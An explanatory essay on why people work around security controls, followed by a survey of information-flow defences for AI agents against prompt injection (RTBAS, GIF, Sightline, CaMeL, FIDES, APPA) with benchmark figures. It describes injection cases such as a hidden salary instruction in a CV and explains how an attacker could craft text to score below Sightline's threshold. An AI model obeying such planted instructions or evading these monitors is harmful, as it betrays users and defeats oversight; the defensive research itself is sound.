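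Linux administrators often do the same with SELinux, a security module that labels files and programs and blocks any access its policy does not allow. If an administrator moves a web page from a home folder to the web server's folder, the file keeps its old label, so SELinux stops the server from reading it even though the ordinary file permissions allow it. The only explanation is a cryptic message in a log. According to *Stop disabling SELinux*, the administrator then tends to check the firewall and the file permissions, grow frustrated, disable SELinux and find that the application works. Disabling SELinux over a problem with one policy also removes the protection of hundreds of others.

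Red Hat's *Permanent Changes in SELinux States and Modes* strongly recommends using permissive mode instead of disabling SELinux. In permissive mode, SELinux logs violations but does not block them, so it gives no protection but does show the administrator what to fix. When SELinux is disabled, it neither logs violations nor labels new files. Anyone who wants to turn it back on has to relabel the disk first, so a temporary fix can easily become permanent.

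Good figures on how often people turn off security controls are hard to find. When someone on a mailing list for the Linux distribution CentOS asked how many production systems used SELinux, Mikesell (2012), in *selinux on/off percentage*, replied that he would also like to know how much staff time went into learning it and setting it up. Wallen (2021), in *Why it's time to stop setting SELinux to Permissive or Disabled*, was still urging administrators to leave it on.

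Some people defeat a control without changing its settings. In *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse lists office workers who use "mouse-jigglers", devices that keep the pointer moving so the screen never locks.

### Moving the work elsewhere

With limited exceptions, the US Department of Defense (DoD) forbids staff to handle non-public information on messaging services it does not control, even if those services seem secure. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) reviewed seven of the office's earlier reports and found repeated violations. Staff sometimes used these services because they thought they were secure, but several of the reports also describe staff who lacked the tools to do their jobs.

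Air Force staff in Romania who were coordinating deliveries of military equipment to Ukraine used personal devices and outside messaging services because their command had not given them the equipment to work on approved systems, or clear guidance on what was classified. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, some employees used unauthorised video apps and their own laptops because parts of the department were unprepared for so many people working from home. Regional commands found that the approved tools did not meet all their needs for communicating with foreign partners. In its response to the 2025 evaluation, the department's chief information office acknowledged that these tools still could not fully meet the need to share unclassified messages with coalition partners.

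Staff who wanted permission to use another service faced confusing rules. The department's policy let the heads of its components approve exceptions but gave them no procedure to follow. A separate 2023 memo required final approval from the department's chief information security officer, but the version of the policy published in March 2025 left out this requirement.

Once work moves to a private app, the department's controls no longer cover it, and managers may not know it has moved. The inspector general asked for an assessment of how many staff used such services. The office responsible for intelligence and security said it could not measure this, partly because of privacy and limits on its authority, and the inspector general disagreed. The seven reports therefore show that the practice recurs, but not how common it is.

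*"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) reports a survey of 1,256 employees at an energy company. They were asked to imagine that some members of a team could not open restricted files they needed for an approaching deadline, and that getting access would take about a week. The most popular response, which 32.6% chose, was to email the whole archive to the team's mailing list. The people who chose it rated its severity as 4 out of 5, so they knew it was risky. The scenario was imagined, but in interviews at the same company, 53% of employees said they had put sensitive data on personal, unencrypted USB drives. They found the company's encrypted drives slower and harder to use.

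### Mislabelling data at the source

Many hospitals use barcodes to prevent medication errors. A nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and a computer checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are right. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) identifies 15 types of workaround, with 31 probable causes, from a study of five US hospitals.

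In one of these workarounds, staff copied patients' barcodes and attached the copies to doorjambs, carts or their own belts. The computer accepts a scanned copy wherever the patient is, so if a nurse scans one patient's copy and gives the medicine to another patient, the computer still records that the right person received it. Nurses who needed several packets to make up a dose also sometimes scanned one packet repeatedly, which hides the mistake if another packet contains a different drug or strength. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a nurse who dealt with a smudged medicine label by copying the label from the hospital's ordering system, which meant the computer was in effect comparing the order with itself.

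Nurses can also override the system openly. In records from four of the hospitals for December 2005, they did so for 10.3% of the medicines they gave and 4.2% of patient identifications. Few of these overrides seem to have involved a nurse disagreeing with a warning. Staff attributed 77% of the medicine overrides to scanning failures without specifying a cause, and another 16% to missing or unreadable barcodes.

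The computer records scans of copied wristbands as successful, so they do not show up in these figures. This makes mislabelling harder to detect than an override or a disabled alarm. Shared passwords cause a similar problem, because one person's actions are recorded under another's name. At the energy company, half the employees shared passwords when colleagues needed access, because changing permissions "would take ages".

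Users of AI agents could mislabel data just as easily. If an agent's software labels everything the user enters as trusted, someone tired of blocked actions could paste the text of a web page into their message. That text would be mislabelled from the start, so the agent could follow an attacker's instructions hidden in it even though the propagation rule worked as designed.

### Why sensible people use workarounds

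Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, used 139 questionnaire responses and 30 interviews to challenge the view, held by many security departments in the 1990s, that users were careless. Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. Several people blamed the rules. One had started writing his password down because he had to change it every month. Others chose simple passwords, or kept the same word and changed the number at the end. These similar passwords were easy to confuse, which gave people another reason to write them down.

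A rule meant to limit the damage from stolen passwords was therefore making them easier to steal. Security staff saw the weak passwords as proof that users were careless and introduced stricter rules. The new rules took more effort to follow, so people had even more reason to avoid them.

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) developed this into a general account of how employees decide whether to follow security rules. The researchers interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and found that people weighed the drawbacks and benefits for themselves against those for the organisation. Employees will put only a limited amount of effort into security, and each security task uses some of it. The researchers call this limit the compliance budget. Sasse gives the example of someone who spent 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords, a total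 of 12 hours in a month of 20 working days.

Suppose a developer will spend 15 minutes a day on security and needs 20 seconds to read an approval prompt properly. That is enough time for 45 prompts. If an agent raises 90, the developer will approve half without reading them and have no time left for other precautions, such as checking whether an unexpected email is genuine. One control's false positives can make people neglect a different control that works well. Similarly, Adams and Sasse observed that people who had to get around one unsuitable password rule began to see all password rules as pointless.

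The budget should not be taken too literally, because interviews about how 17 people explain their decisions cannot establish a fixed limit on the effort people will make. The limit probably also depends on what else is at stake. In the energy company's survey, most of those who commented on the file-sharing problem said that missing the deadline would certainly cause harm, while breaking the rule only might.

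Sometimes people cannot follow the rule. Some employees at the energy company had encrypted drives that were too small for their files, and others had run out of space on the network. Managers often tolerated workarounds because they also wanted the work done. One manager described new members of a project using someone else's login until their own access arrived.

### Training and enforcement

Managers often respond to workarounds with more training, and some evidence supports this. Adams and Sasse concluded that inadequate knowledge was a root cause of insecure behaviour. One employee thought a stranger would be unlikely to guess his wife's maiden name, although password-cracking programs try common names automatically. Some workers at the energy company believed that deleting files from a USB drive made them unrecoverable. Training can correct such mistakes. Koppel and colleagues also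 report that targeted teaching helped hospital staff use the barcode equipment more efficiently.

But training won't solve the problem if people already understand the risk, as most of those who chose to email the restricted files seem to have done. Loutfi and Jøsang (2017) wrote that password habits had not improved dramatically over the previous decade despite efforts to educate users. In the Bentham's Gaze post *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), a University College London researcher likewise noted that employees may not adopt the behaviour that policies and advice recommend.

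US defence leaders issued several memos between 2016 and 2023 reminding staff of the information security rules, but violations continued. In 2025 the inspector general recommended adding the risks of outside messaging services to the department's annual cyber training. The chief information office objected that another compulsory course already covered unauthorised disclosures on messaging apps. The inspector general replied that current training must be insufficient because staff were still breaking the rules. If staff were breaking the rules because they lacked suitable tools, though, the violations don't show that the training was insufficient. The inspector general also recommended providing such tools. The reminders may still have prevented some violations. In September 2025, 22 of the 48 recommendations in the seven earlier reports were still open, including some on training and some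 on equipment.

Punishment is hard to use when rule-breaking is widespread. Kirlappos and colleagues mention a company that threatened to dismiss anyone who broke one of its main security rules. Carrying out the threat would have meant dismissing half its workforce every month.

Technical enforcement is more reliable, since a company can configure its laptops to reject unencrypted drives. But if the encrypted drives are still too small, people may email the files instead. Koppel and colleagues similarly doubted that repeating rules or adding new ones would reduce workarounds in hospitals. However strict the rule, a nurse cannot scan a wristband that is under a sterile dressing or use a scanner with a dead battery. One group of hospitals replaced the batteries in all its machines.

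Enforcing a rule is more likely to work if the rule also becomes easier to follow. Claude Code's auto mode sets aside broad allow-rules, but it also removes most of the prompts that led people to write them. It does not delete the rules, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

### How a stricter rule can protect less

The earlier comparison of a strict and a laxer rule multiplied three shares, and each kind of workaround lowers one of them:

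protection = share of work still under the control × share of harmful cases flagged × share of flags heeded

Standing exceptions, disabled controls and private channels reduce the first share. Mislabelling reduces the second, and approving without reading reduces the third. The following values are invented to compare a moderate rule with a stricter one that flags every harmful case but also many more harmless ones:

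| | Moderate rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Work still under the control | 95% | 75% |
| Harmful cases flagged | 90% | 100% |
| Flags heeded | 80% | 40% |
| Protection | 68% | 30% |

The strict rule would do better in a laboratory test that measured only missed cases, but in use it stops less than half as much harm as the moderate rule. If people behaved the same way under both rules, the strict rule would be better, stopping 0.95 × 1 × 0.80, or 76%, of harmful cases. Even a small change in behaviour can cancel this advantage. If the share of work done under the control fell from 95% to 90%, and the share of flags people heeded fell from 80% to 76%, the strict rule would stop 0.90 × 1 × 0.76, or 68%, the same as the moderate rule.

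The formula assumes that harmful cases are spread evenly across the work. If people move only routine, harmless tasks outside the control, they lose little protection. But if they move 10% of their work and that 10% contains 30% of the harmful cases, the first share should be 70%, not 90%. The third share should count only flags on harmful cases, since someone who dismisses false alarms may still take the real ones seriously.

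Anthropic's figures can be used to estimate how many dangerous commands manual approval and an automatic classifier would each stop in Claude Code. If checks are off in 25% of sessions, every dangerous command in the other sessions triggers a prompt, and users refuse 13.6% of those commands, as the paid testers did, then manual approval stops 0.75 × 0.136, or about 10%, of all dangerous commands. This is probably too high in one respect, because broad allow-rules would let some commands through without a prompt. A classifier that automatically blocked 89% of dangerous commands in the same sessions would stop 0.75 × 0.89, or about 67%. It would flag fewer dangerous commands than a rule that asks about everything, but it would not depend on a person to act on each flag. Both estimates are approximate, given the limits of the tester experiment.

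A control can be worth keeping even if people often work around it. In one year, the barcode systems at four of the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied raised 23,828 alerts that apparently led staff to change the medicine or the patient. That was nearly four for every 1,000 times staff gave a medicine or identified a patient. Hospitals could also prevent many overrides without making the rule stricter by using more durable wristbands, since missing or unreadable ones accounted for 60% of the patient overrides with a recorded cause.

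## Tracking which inputs a model used

A more precise propagation rule could spare users of AI agents some needless blocks. Under permissive propagation, an output keeps only the labels of the inputs that influenced it. In Microsoft's email example, this would let through the reply to Marco about lunch.

### Why it is hard to rule out an influence

An analysis of ordinary code can sometimes prove that an input has no effect. For example, no value of a can change the result of "a xor a", and TnFix discards only field chains that cannot occur in the program. Such proofs are rarely possible for a language model. It produces each token using attention, which gives every earlier token a weight and combines information from them accordingly. Many weights are tiny, but hardly any are exactly zero, so a strict analysis has to conclude that every earlier token influenced each new one. *GIF* (Štorek,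 Holzer and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that noninterference is too strong a target for language models.

Analysts have long had to track data through components whose code they cannot examine, such as a remote web server. According to *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), existing techniques for this all assume that the component maps inputs to outputs in a fixed way, but a language model does not.

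Searching the output for pieces of the input is not enough either. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes explicit propagation, where fragments of the input appear in the output, from implicit propagation, where the input controls a decision but none of its text appears in the output. The agent that declines a meeting because it has read about a merger is an example of implicit propagation.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still lists the question as open and suggests three approaches: measuring how much information an output carries about each input, removing or changing inputs to see how the output changes, and studying the model's internal workings. Researchers have tried versions of all three.

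### Rerunning the model with fewer documents

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, look for a smaller set of documents that would have produced nearly the same answer. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question using all the documents.
2. The software picks a less restrictive label and sets aside every document that this label does not cover.
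3. It calculates how likely the model would have been to write the same answer from the remaining documents. If the answer is still likely enough, it tries an even less restrictive label.
4. The model writes a new answer from the smallest set that passed. The software returns this answer with the lower label and discards the first one.

The third step uses perplexity, which is 1 divided by the (geometric) average probability that the model gives to each token of the answer. A reduced set passes if

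perplexity with the reduced set − perplexity with all documents ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance that the designer chooses. In one of the test conversations, a user asks for the population of New York City. A trusted page says about 8.4 million, an untrusted page says about 8 million, and the model answers 8.4 million. Suppose the average probability is 0.80 with both pages and 0.75 with only the trusted one. Perplexity rises from 1.25 to 1.33, which is within a tolerance of 0.2, so the software can drop the untrusted page. If the answer had come from the untrusted page, the probability might have fallen to 0.4. Perplexity would then be 2.5, and the untrusted label would stay.

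Two labels leave one reduced set to test, but 14 documents that each have their own label give 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible sets. To save time, the search skips the subsets of any set that fails. A skipped subset could still have succeeded, because extra documents can distract a model, so the search may miss a less restrictive label.

The fourth step makes the method safe. The search can make mistakes, and a planted instruction might mislead it, but the model writes the final answer without seeing the documents that the software removed, so the answer's wording cannot depend on them. A narrow leak remains because the search reads every document. If the software can release an answer only when a secret document turns out to be irrelevant, releasing the answer reveals something about that document.

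An attacker can also make the method less useful by putting distracting text in an untrusted source. Siddiqui and colleagues note that this text can stop the software from finding a better label. The answer then stays labelled untrusted, which is safe but may block the user's work.

The tests used Llama 2, a family of models from 2023. Of 3,465 questions about pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles, only 647, or 19%, could have a less restrictive label. The method found that label in 57% of those cases with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. Of 40 hand-written agent conversations, 20 could have a less restrictive label, and the method found it in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in 9 with the smaller model and 16 with the larger. The new answers were about as close to the reference answers as the originals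 were. The results are promising, but 20 conversations are too few to show how well the method would work in a real office.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, leaves out the rerun method for simplicity, though its framework could accommodate it.

### Screening an agent's history

An agent chooses actions as well as writing answers, and it may take dozens of steps. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, with four to six levels of labels, the search by Siddiqui and colleagues would typically need 16 to 64 extra model calls per response. RTBAS instead uses a screener that picks out the relevant parts of the agent's history all at once.

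The software joins the labels of those parts to get the label for the next step. It masks anything with a more restrictive label, and the model uses what is left to choose its action. If the policy does not allow that action under the new label, the software asks the user whether to allow it.

One version of the screener is a second language model that receives the history in numbered parts and lists the ones the next step needs. The other version runs a small open model on the same text and feeds its attention weights into a neural network trained to recognise dependencies. This network was right in 81% of test cases. The security guarantee comes from the masking, so it does not depend on this accuracy, which would be too low to support it. If the screener wrongly discards something, the model has to work without it.

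RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy across 629 test cases in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with planted attacks. In one case, it did not track a possible injection because the text came from the user and was therefore labelled trusted. Without an attack, task completion fell by 10% with the judging model and 7.4% with the attention screener.

The averages don't show how sharply completion rates dropped on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. Agents completed only 22% of these tasks with the judging model and 33% with the attention screener. Many of them required the agent to read an untrusted web page and act on it. The untrusted label was correct, so better tracking could not have removed it. Some of these tasks could have gone ahead with a user's approval, but the test skipped blocked actions instead of asking for it.

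Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks involving private data, such as booking a flight with a stored credit card. The table shows how many tasks had each kind of error.

| Method | Asked the user unnecessarily | Failed to ask when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every action | 11 | 0 |
| Mask all private data and never ask | 0 | 19 |
| RTBAS with a judging model | 3 | 4 |
| RTBAS with attention | 6 | 4 |

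An agent that failed to ask might try to book the flight without the card number, but this did not leak data because the software had already masked it. Screening roughly doubled the time and cost of AgentDojo's banking tasks.

### Measuring influence without a rerun

A system can avoid the second run by keeping the original output and dropping the labels of inputs that seem not to have affected it. But if it drops a label by mistake, the result is a false negative: the output may contain secret data without being marked as such.

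Suppose the same secret appears in two documents. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so testing them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. If the system then drops both labels but keeps the original answer, it releases the secret as public. Rerunning the model without either document avoids this, because the new answer could not contain the secret.

GIF measures a passage's influence by making small changes to its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and estimating how much they affect the probabilities of the next token. In an example by Štorek and colleagues, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to this instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining text.

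The method comes with a computer-checked proof that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF score + o(τ)

Here U is a small random change to the passage, Y is the next token, and I(U; Y) is the information the token carries about the change. τ is the variance of the change, and o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The proof therefore covers small changes to a passage but not replacing it with a different one.

This matters most when the model is confident. Suppose a model marks an email as urgent with a probability of 99.99%. Small changes to the email barely affect that probability, so GIF measures almost no influence, even though a different email might have received a different answer. *Sightline* tested this on the fifth of outputs in which models were most confident. When comparing an input that the output used with one that it did not, GIF ranked the used one higher 63% to 75% of the time, depending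 on the model, while Sightline did so 91% to 96% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. *Sightline* used its own code for all the rival methods, but it also included a modified version of GIF that did better than the original.

### How Sightline scores an input

Sightline works on prompts with placeholders, which are slots that a program fills with data such as a user's question or a retrieved document. It runs a model once over the finished prompt and output, and measures the attention from the output to each placeholder. The model computes attention in many components called heads, and Sightline records three numbers per head for each placeholder. For Qwen3-8B, one of the models tested, that is 3,456 numbers per placeholder.

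Attention alone does not show that a model used an input. A model may attend strongly to a punctuation mark that separates two parts of a prompt without using it in the answer. The paper also constructs a theoretical case in which an input receives about two billionths of a head's attention, yet changing that input would reverse the output. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate use, and scores each placeholder.

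Three language models supplied the labels by judging whether each output visibly reflected each input. An input counts as used if the output copies or transforms it, or if it determines a decision. This standard is weaker than noninterference because it misses any influence that leaves no visible sign. For example, if an agent politely declines a meeting because of a merger, the models might fail to make the connection and label the refusal as unrelated to the merger.

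Scoring a call takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds, and recording attention while Qwen3-8B generates text adds about 2% to the running time. If the model is closed, an open model can process the closed model's prompt and output instead; this was similarly accurate in tests.

### Setting the threshold

Sightline keeps the labels of placeholders that score above a threshold. To set it, the designer chooses an acceptable miss rate α, such as 1%, and then calibrates on labelled examples:

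1. Collect examples from many families of software repositories, where a family is a repository and its copies. Call the number of families n.
2. From each family, pick one place in the code that calls a model, then pick one input that the output really used. Both choices are random.
3. Sort the n scores of these inputs from lowest to highest.
4. Calculate k = α(n + 1), rounded down, and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold.

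With 999 families and a 1% miss rate, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If a new input that the model used comes from the same kind of source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This bound holds however good or bad the scores are, but if they are poor, the threshold must be so low that few unused inputs fall below it.

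The method picks only one input per family because inputs from the same program tend to have similar scores, and Sightline may miss them together. It also needs at least 99 families for a 1% miss rate. With fewer, k is zero and Sightline has to keep every label.

### Most inputs do flow

The main test used prompts from 2,103 repository families held out from training. A language model filled in plausible values for the placeholders because the researchers could not record real ones at that scale. Depending on the model, 12% to 14% of the inputs did not reach the output. Calibrated to a 1% miss rate, Sightline removed 43.9% to 65.6% of these spurious flows, 1.6 to 2.6 times as many as the best competing method for each model. It still removed 43.8% to 60.1% when calibrated on a different collection of programs.

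These results are a clear improvement over earlier methods, but few of the labels are unnecessary to begin with. Out of 1,000 inputs, about 870 reach the output, so even a perfect tracker would remove only about 130 labels. Sightline would remove between 57 and 85 of those 130 and wrongly remove about 9 of the 870 correct ones. More than 900 labels would remain, nearly all of them correct.

Small reductions like this have little effect on a long session. In the earlier example, 10% of the items an agent read were untrusted, and 88% of 20-read sessions became tainted. If a perfect tracker could ignore 13% of the untrusted items, 84% of sessions would still become tainted. Better tracking therefore cannot end label creep, and Gregory and colleagues found that rearranging the agents could not end it either.

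The share of unused inputs may be higher for agents, though. Programmers put a placeholder in a prompt because they expect the model to need it, while an agent's history fills up with results that matter for only one step. If the software labels each action separately, it can ignore a web page that the agent read earlier but didn't use for that action. Label tracking would then help most in long sessions with several unrelated tasks.

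*Sightline* also compares the methods on 120 steps taken by an agent running Qwen3-8B during replayed AgentDojo attacks. With a target miss rate of 5%, Sightline removed 50.0% of the labels from inputs that did not influence an action, at a measured miss rate of 3.9% per episode. The next-best method removed 38.3%, and the other six removed at most 15.7%.

### When an attacker chooses the input

Kolluri and colleagues explain that with the conservative merge and correct source labels, every tool call either satisfies the policy or is blocked, whatever text an attacker writes. Sightline's guarantee is an average over inputs like those in the calibration set, so it could have an average miss rate of 1% and still miss every flow in one unusual program.

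Misses can also accumulate when data passes through several steps. If each step independently has a 1% chance of losing a label, about 10% of labels will be lost over ten steps.

Some attention heads lower an input's score when they attend to it, so an attacker could look for instructions that the agent obeys but that attract those heads. If Sightline uses an open model, the attacker could run the same model and try many versions before sending one. Calibration does not protect against this, because the attacker does not pick text at random from ordinary programs and can keep searching until an input scores below the threshold.

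The agent test included 34 tool calls that carried out an attacker's instructions. Sightline blocked all of them under a policy that stopped any consequential action with an untrusted label. The result was the same when only outputs containing an attack counted as untrusted, which rules out accidental blocks caused by labels from harmless outputs. But if the 34 calls were independent, the true rate of missed attacks could be as high as about 8%. The attacks were also standard AgentDojo ones, written to take control of an agent, and the paper reports no tests with attacks designed to fool Sightline's scores.

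Designers could combine the two approaches by using Sightline to choose which inputs to remove and then running the model again without them. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that other ways of estimating influence could replace their own. The second run would take more time, and its output might differ from the first. But the removed inputs could not influence the new output, so it would not need their labels even if Sightline had scored them wrongly.

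## Keeping labelled data out of the main context

Sightline and the other tracking methods work out which labels an output needs after the model has read everything. A designer can instead keep the propagation rule strict and stop labelled data from reaching the part of the agent that acts. GitHub's integrity filter does this by discarding untrusted material, but an agent often needs that material. Other designs let a separate component read the data and pass on as little of it as possible.

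### Sub-computations in LIO

The idea comes from floating-label systems, in which a program's current label rises to cover everything it reads. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in Haskell* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2011) presented LIO, a library that adds such labels to Haskell programs. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2012) illustrated LIO with a website for reviewing conference papers.

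Suppose a program on that site has to convert a confidential review to HTML and then write to a public log. If it opens the review, its label rises to confidential and it can no longer write to the log. LIO's toLabeled function avoids this by running the conversion separately:

1. The program chooses a label for the result in advance, such as "confidential".
2. LIO runs the conversion as a sub-computation, which may read nothing above that label.
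3. When the conversion finishes, LIO restores the program's earlier label.
4. The program receives the HTML in a sealed container marked "confidential".

The program can now write to the log. It can also store the container or pass it on, but opening the container raises the program's label. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) explains that returning the result outside the container would allow trivial leaks. The function therefore keeps the data's restrictions in place and only delays the rise in the program's label until the program needs the contents, which may never happen.

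### Two models, or a plan written in advance

The designs for AI agents differ in what they pass back, as a task adapted from an example by Kravchenko and colleagues shows. An agent has to read a bug report on a public web page and file a ticket in its company's internal tracker. The tracker accepts calls only from a trusted context, because otherwise a stranger could get the agent to change or delete tickets. An agent with a single context label becomes untrusted as soon as it reads the page, so the tracker refuses the ticket.

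In 2023 Willison proposed using two models. The privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, while the quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. Filing the ticket takes three steps:

1. The privileged model requests the page. The software stores it as PAGE without showing it to that model.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of the bug in PAGE. The quarantined model writes one, and the software stores it as SUMMARY.
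3. The privileged model tells the tracker to file a ticket with the text SUMMARY, and the software fills in the text.

If the page contains an instruction to delete every ticket, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything, though it could still write a misleading summary. The decision to file the ticket is trusted but the ticket's text is not, so the tracker's policy has to treat the two separately.

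Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) point out in *Language-Based Agent Control* that this pattern is one use of toLabeled, with the quarantined model as the sub-computation. Their system, Elba, runs agents inside LIO and lets the sub-agent keep its tools. After reading the bug report, the sub-agent could look up a second public page, but LIO would stop it from changing the tracker.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, has the privileged model write the whole plan as a program before anything reads the page:

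```
page := fetch(url)
bug := quarantined("extract the title and severity", page)
file_ticket(bug.title, bug.severity)
```

Nothing on the page can add a fourth line to the program. CaMeL also labels the values in the program and checks each tool call against a policy. If the program also read a customer's private record, the policy could stop it from putting that record in a public ticket.

### Variables the agent may open

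FIDES, the Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, plans one step at a time and hides data only if adding it to the context would raise the context's label. For example, when an agent lists bank transactions, it may see the amounts and dates but get a variable name in place of each description, because the sender wrote the description.

To file the ticket, FIDES stores the page in a variable, has an isolated model summarise it into a second variable and passes that variable to the tracker. This works like the two-model pattern, except that the agent may also open a variable, and its context then takes on that variable's label. If the agent opens the page to see which team should fix the bug, its context becomes untrusted and the tracker refuses the ticket.

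The agent can reduce this cost by asking the isolated model for a restricted type of answer. FIDES adds the type to the label and orders types by how much information they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A policy can then let the agent file a ticket after opening an (untrusted, yes/no) value but not an (untrusted, free text) one. The page still influences the agent, but only through one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction.

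FIDES has been an experimental part of Microsoft's Agent Framework since May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the framework hides untrusted tool results by default and sends them to an isolated model when the agent needs to process them. This takes an extra model call, and the agent has to work from summaries. The isolated model answers one question at a time and can't hold a longer exchange. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public, so it doesn't hide them.

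### Reading in a disposable branch

In APPA the agent does the reading itself, in a temporary copy of its conversation:

1. The agent fixes the form of the answer before the page arrives. For the ticket, this might be a number within a set range, a severity from a list and a software component from another list.
2. The software starts a branch with a copy of the conversation so far and the same label.
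3. The branch fetches the page and becomes untrusted.
4. The branch submits its answer. The software checks the answer against the form, passes the values to the main conversation and discards the rest.
5. The main agent files the ticket, provided the company's policy accepts values in that form as trusted.

The form may contain yes/no values, numbers within limits, choices from lists and limited collections of these, but no free text.

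The branch has to start with the main conversation's label because the branch can see everything in that conversation. If it started with a clean label, an agent that had read a secret could open a branch and publish the secret from there. Discarding a branch does not undo its actions. Any email it sent stays sent, and APPA keeps a record of it for later checks.

When APPA blocks an action, it gives the agent a list of permitted ways to proceed. These may include reading the data in a branch, completing a required earlier step or getting approval for that one call.

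### How many tasks agents still complete

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and Zhou and colleagues reran it on the Slack tasks. Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on AgentThreatBench, a public set of 24 tasks, and on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office scenarios. The table shows the share of tasks completed with and without policy checks. The AgentDojo rows cover tasks without attacks, while the APPA rows include attacks.

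| Agent | Tasks | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | AgentDojo, average of four settings | 84% | 42% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, average of four settings | 61% | 50% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, banking | 67–71% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Slack | 62–81% | 19–29% |
| Elba | AgentDojo, Slack | 67–86% | 38–48% |
| APPA | AgentThreatBench | 90% | 71% |
| APPA | Bench-Corp | 91% | 89% |

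The checks lowered an ordinary agent's task completion by 42 percentage points, and FIDES recovered only about 8 of them. With checks on, FIDES raised completion from 20% to 48% on Slack tasks but lowered it from 73% to 41% on travel tasks. The policy let many travel tools run in an untrusted context anyway, so hiding the data in variables only made the work harder. The model, GPT-4o, often confused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

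In the same tests, no attack succeeded against either FIDES or the ordinary agent when the checks were on. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES and 152 against the ordinary agent, after a manual review of the scoring. FIDES did better because it hid most attacks from its agent, but the agent could still open a variable and obey the instructions it found there.

AgentDojo's attacks have since become too easy to resist. Zhou and colleagues found that four recent models withstood all 105 Slack attacks they tried, even without policy checks. They therefore simulated a worst case in which any sub-agent that read an attack received the attacker's text as its only instructions. Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without the policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them in 2,940 runs. The policies also reduced the share of user tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

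APPA lost less than 2 percentage points on Bench-Corp but 19 on AgentThreatBench. Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's mechanisms, so AgentThreatBench is probably a better guide to how APPA would perform on other people's work. But some of the 19-point loss came from the scoring. Three tasks usually failed because a correct answer in the preset form lacked the exact phrase the test required.

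Across both test sets, APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the instructions. No attack succeeded in its 1,320 guarded runs, whereas attacks succeeded in 30% to 38% of Bench-Corp runs when the policies were off. But the guarded runs repeated only 44 different tasks. If we count tasks instead of runs, the true attack success rate could be as high as about 7%.

Kravchenko and colleagues also removed APPA's recovery features one at a time, using one model on Bench-Corp. The full system completed 88.0% of tasks, compared with 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without recovery plans. No attack succeeded in any of these tests. A strict check can therefore stop attacks but leave most tasks unfinished if the agent has no permitted way to continue after a block.

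In the same comparison, two configurations of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp tasks, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of their runs. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote both configurations themselves. The policies left out several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as exactly who may receive a message and which step must come first, so an agent could break those rules without violating any policy FIDES enforced. The result is good evidence that these policies did not fit the tasks, but weak evidence against FIDES's way of hiding data.

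### When the next step depends on the page

Hiding data works best when the agent can plan without it. An agent can choose every step in advance if it has to file a ticket whatever a page contains, but not if it should file one only when the page reports a real bug, because something has to read the page first. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* calls the second kind of task data-dependent, and classifies 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks that way.

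An agent can still do a data-dependent task safely if the developer can list the possible next steps. In one FIDES example, a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The isolated model answers yes or no and, if yes, puts the date, time and participants into a variable. The agent passes this variable to the calendar without reading its contents. A hostile email could cause a bogus meeting but could not make the agent send money.

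The next step in other tasks depends entirely on the text. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. If a FIDES agent opens the file, its context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks the payment. A short list of possible answers would not help, because the user has asked the agent to do whatever the file requires.

Writing the plan first doesn't solve this. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on that task with its policies off, the model wrote a program that went through the file's instructions and ran the matching tool for each one. Two attacks succeeded without changing the plan, because the plan let whoever had written the file choose which tools ran.

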